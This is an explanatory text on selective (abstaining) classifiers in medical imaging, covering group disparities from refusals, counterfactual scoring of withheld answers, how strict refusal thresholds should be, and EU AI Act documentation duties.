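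Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers that could refuse cases on five collections of images and text. Refusals raised average accuracy on all five, but results varied for the group with the lowest accuracy. On celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the system refused more. On chest X-rays and two other collections, it rose at some refusal rates and fell at others. On pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the system refused half of all cases, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose more, from 77% to 95%.

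Letting a classifier refuse uncertain cases can raise its accuracy for one group and lower it for another, depending on how each group's margins are distributed. A prediction's margin is its confidence if the prediction is correct, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system refuses every case with a margin between −1 and 1. If a group's average margin is 1, refusals raise accuracy from 84% on all cases to 96% on the cases the system answers. If the average is −0.25, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, because more of the confident answers are wrong than right. With curves of this shape, refusals raise accuracy for any group that starts above 50% and lower it for any that starts below.

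Jones and colleagues compare each system with an imaginary one that keeps the same number of correct and wrong answers overall but ignores group when choosing which to keep. In the chest-tube example, the imaginary system would keep 65 correct and 54 wrong answers for patients without a tube, an accuracy of 55%, compared with the real system's 30%. The real systems did substantially worse than the imaginary ones for their worst groups.

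Suppose a doctor examines the refused patients and always finds the fluid. The hospital then detects it in 780 of the 800 patients with a tube (97.5%) and 130 of the 200 without one (65%). The gap between the groups narrows from 50 points to 32.5, even though it widened among the answered cases. If nobody examines the refused patients, the hospital detects the fluid in 77.5% of patients with a tube and 15% of those without one, and the gap widens to 62.5 points.

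Jones and colleagues found that when they first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate on every group, refusals improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires group labels, which a developer may not have. The developer also has to know which groups matter, and a worst-case search could help find them.

Refusal rates can differ between groups even if accuracy doesn't. *Retinograd-AI* (2025), a program that checks the quality of images of patients with inherited eye diseases, accepted 80.2% of images from White patients and 67.7% from Asian and mixed patients. It accepted 39% of images from children under 15. It accepted 93.1% of images from patients with faults in one gene and 27.1% from patients with faults in another. Some of these differences may come from the disease or from how hard it is to photograph a young child, so they don't prove that the program is biased.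 Whatever the cause, a family whose image is refused may have to come back for another scan.

A rule based on an audit could cause the same problem. If the skin clinic refuses photographs with low average brightness, it may refuse more patients with dark skin, including some whose photographs are well lit. The auditor should compare refusal rates across skin tones before adopting the rule. Measuring the lighting from a gray card next to the mole might work better.

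### Scoring the answers nobody saw

An outside auditor often can't tell how well a classifier would have done on the inputs it refused, and its accuracy on the inputs it answered may be a poor guide. In a simulation in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, two classifiers got 86% and 81% of their answered cases right. If they had answered every case, they would have got 86% and 74% right. This accuracy over all cases is the paper's counterfactual score. It matters if people might use the hidden answers later, for example because no doctor is available.

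If the system occasionally answers inputs of the kind it usually refuses, the auditor can estimate the score it would get by answering everything. Suppose it answers 900 of 1,000 photographs and gets 855 (95%) of them right. The other 100 are dark, and it usually refuses dark photographs, but it answers 20 of them, chosen at random, and gets 12 right. Each of the 20 represents five dark photographs, so the system would probably have got about 60 of the 100 right. Its estimated score is (855 + 60)/1,000 = 91.5%.

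Real refusals depend on many features at once, so the recommended method also predicts the score for each input. It takes the average of

m(x) + (a/p(x)) · (s − m(x))

where m(x) is the predicted score, s is the actual score, and p(x) is the chance that the system answers an input like x. If the system answers, a is 1, and the second term corrects the prediction, with more weight for inputs that the system seldom answers. If it refuses, a is 0 and only the prediction counts. In the simulation, the method's margins of error were about half as wide as those from weighting alone.

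The calculation fails if p(x), the chance that the system answers input x, is zero, because the system could be arbitrarily bad at inputs it always refuses and nobody would know. The paper therefore requires every input to have some chance of an answer, and suggests that safety-critical uses may need a policy to enforce this. Showing patients unreliable answers just to measure the system's errors would be hard to defend. A regulator could instead require the developer to give the auditor a random sample of the answers the system withheld, after a doctor has diagnosed each patient.

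The counterfactual score doesn't measure whether the system refuses the right inputs. Two systems with the same classifier get the same score even if one refuses the inputs it would get wrong and the other refuses at random. An earlier measure that the paper discusses gives credit for refusing inputs the classifier would have got wrong, so it is more useful for choosing a refusal rule. The counterfactual score is more useful for deciding whether the classifier could serve as a backup.

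### How strict should a refusal rule be?

The case for a strict rule is that a wrong all-clear may end a patient's care, while a refusal gives someone another chance to find the disease. In Germany, examining every patient who got no result would have found 130 cases of moderate or severe disease. A strict rule also protects against failures that an audit has found but the developer can't yet fix.

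Patients who miss their appointments weaken this argument but don't overturn it. Someone who is refused and never sees a doctor is in much the same position as someone who gets a wrong all-clear, except that nobody has told her she is healthy. But if the classifier would have correctly reported disease, the refusal may have deprived her of the warning that would have persuaded her to go.

One objection to refusals is that developers can improve their reported accuracy by passing difficult cases to somebody else. Brant and colleagues describe unusable images as a significant cost to patients and health systems, and say that clinics could adjust the quality threshold. Specialists in their study could read more photographs than the program accepted, which suggests that some refusals were unnecessary. If the threshold is strict, refused patients can also take up appointments that sicker patients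 need.

Chow's threshold treats the cost of a refusal as fixed, but the clinic can often lower that cost. A nurse can turn on a light and retake the photograph, or a specialist can review it remotely before asking the patient to travel. These steps make a stricter rule practical. If the only alternative is a distant appointment that half the patients will miss, the clinic should probably fix that before adopting a stricter rule. Refused patients should also have their own row in the Ethical Matrix, since their interests differ from those of patients who get an answer.

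### What EU law requires developers to document

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used in medicine, hiring and lending, to document much of what a worst-case audit looks for. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the tested and expected levels of accuracy and robustness, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation that covers testing, limits on performance and foreseeable unintended outcomes. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans, and measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. None of these provisions specifically requires developers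 to report refusal rates, but a system that refuses a third of older patients has a limit that its users need to know about. The Act originally applied these duties to uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
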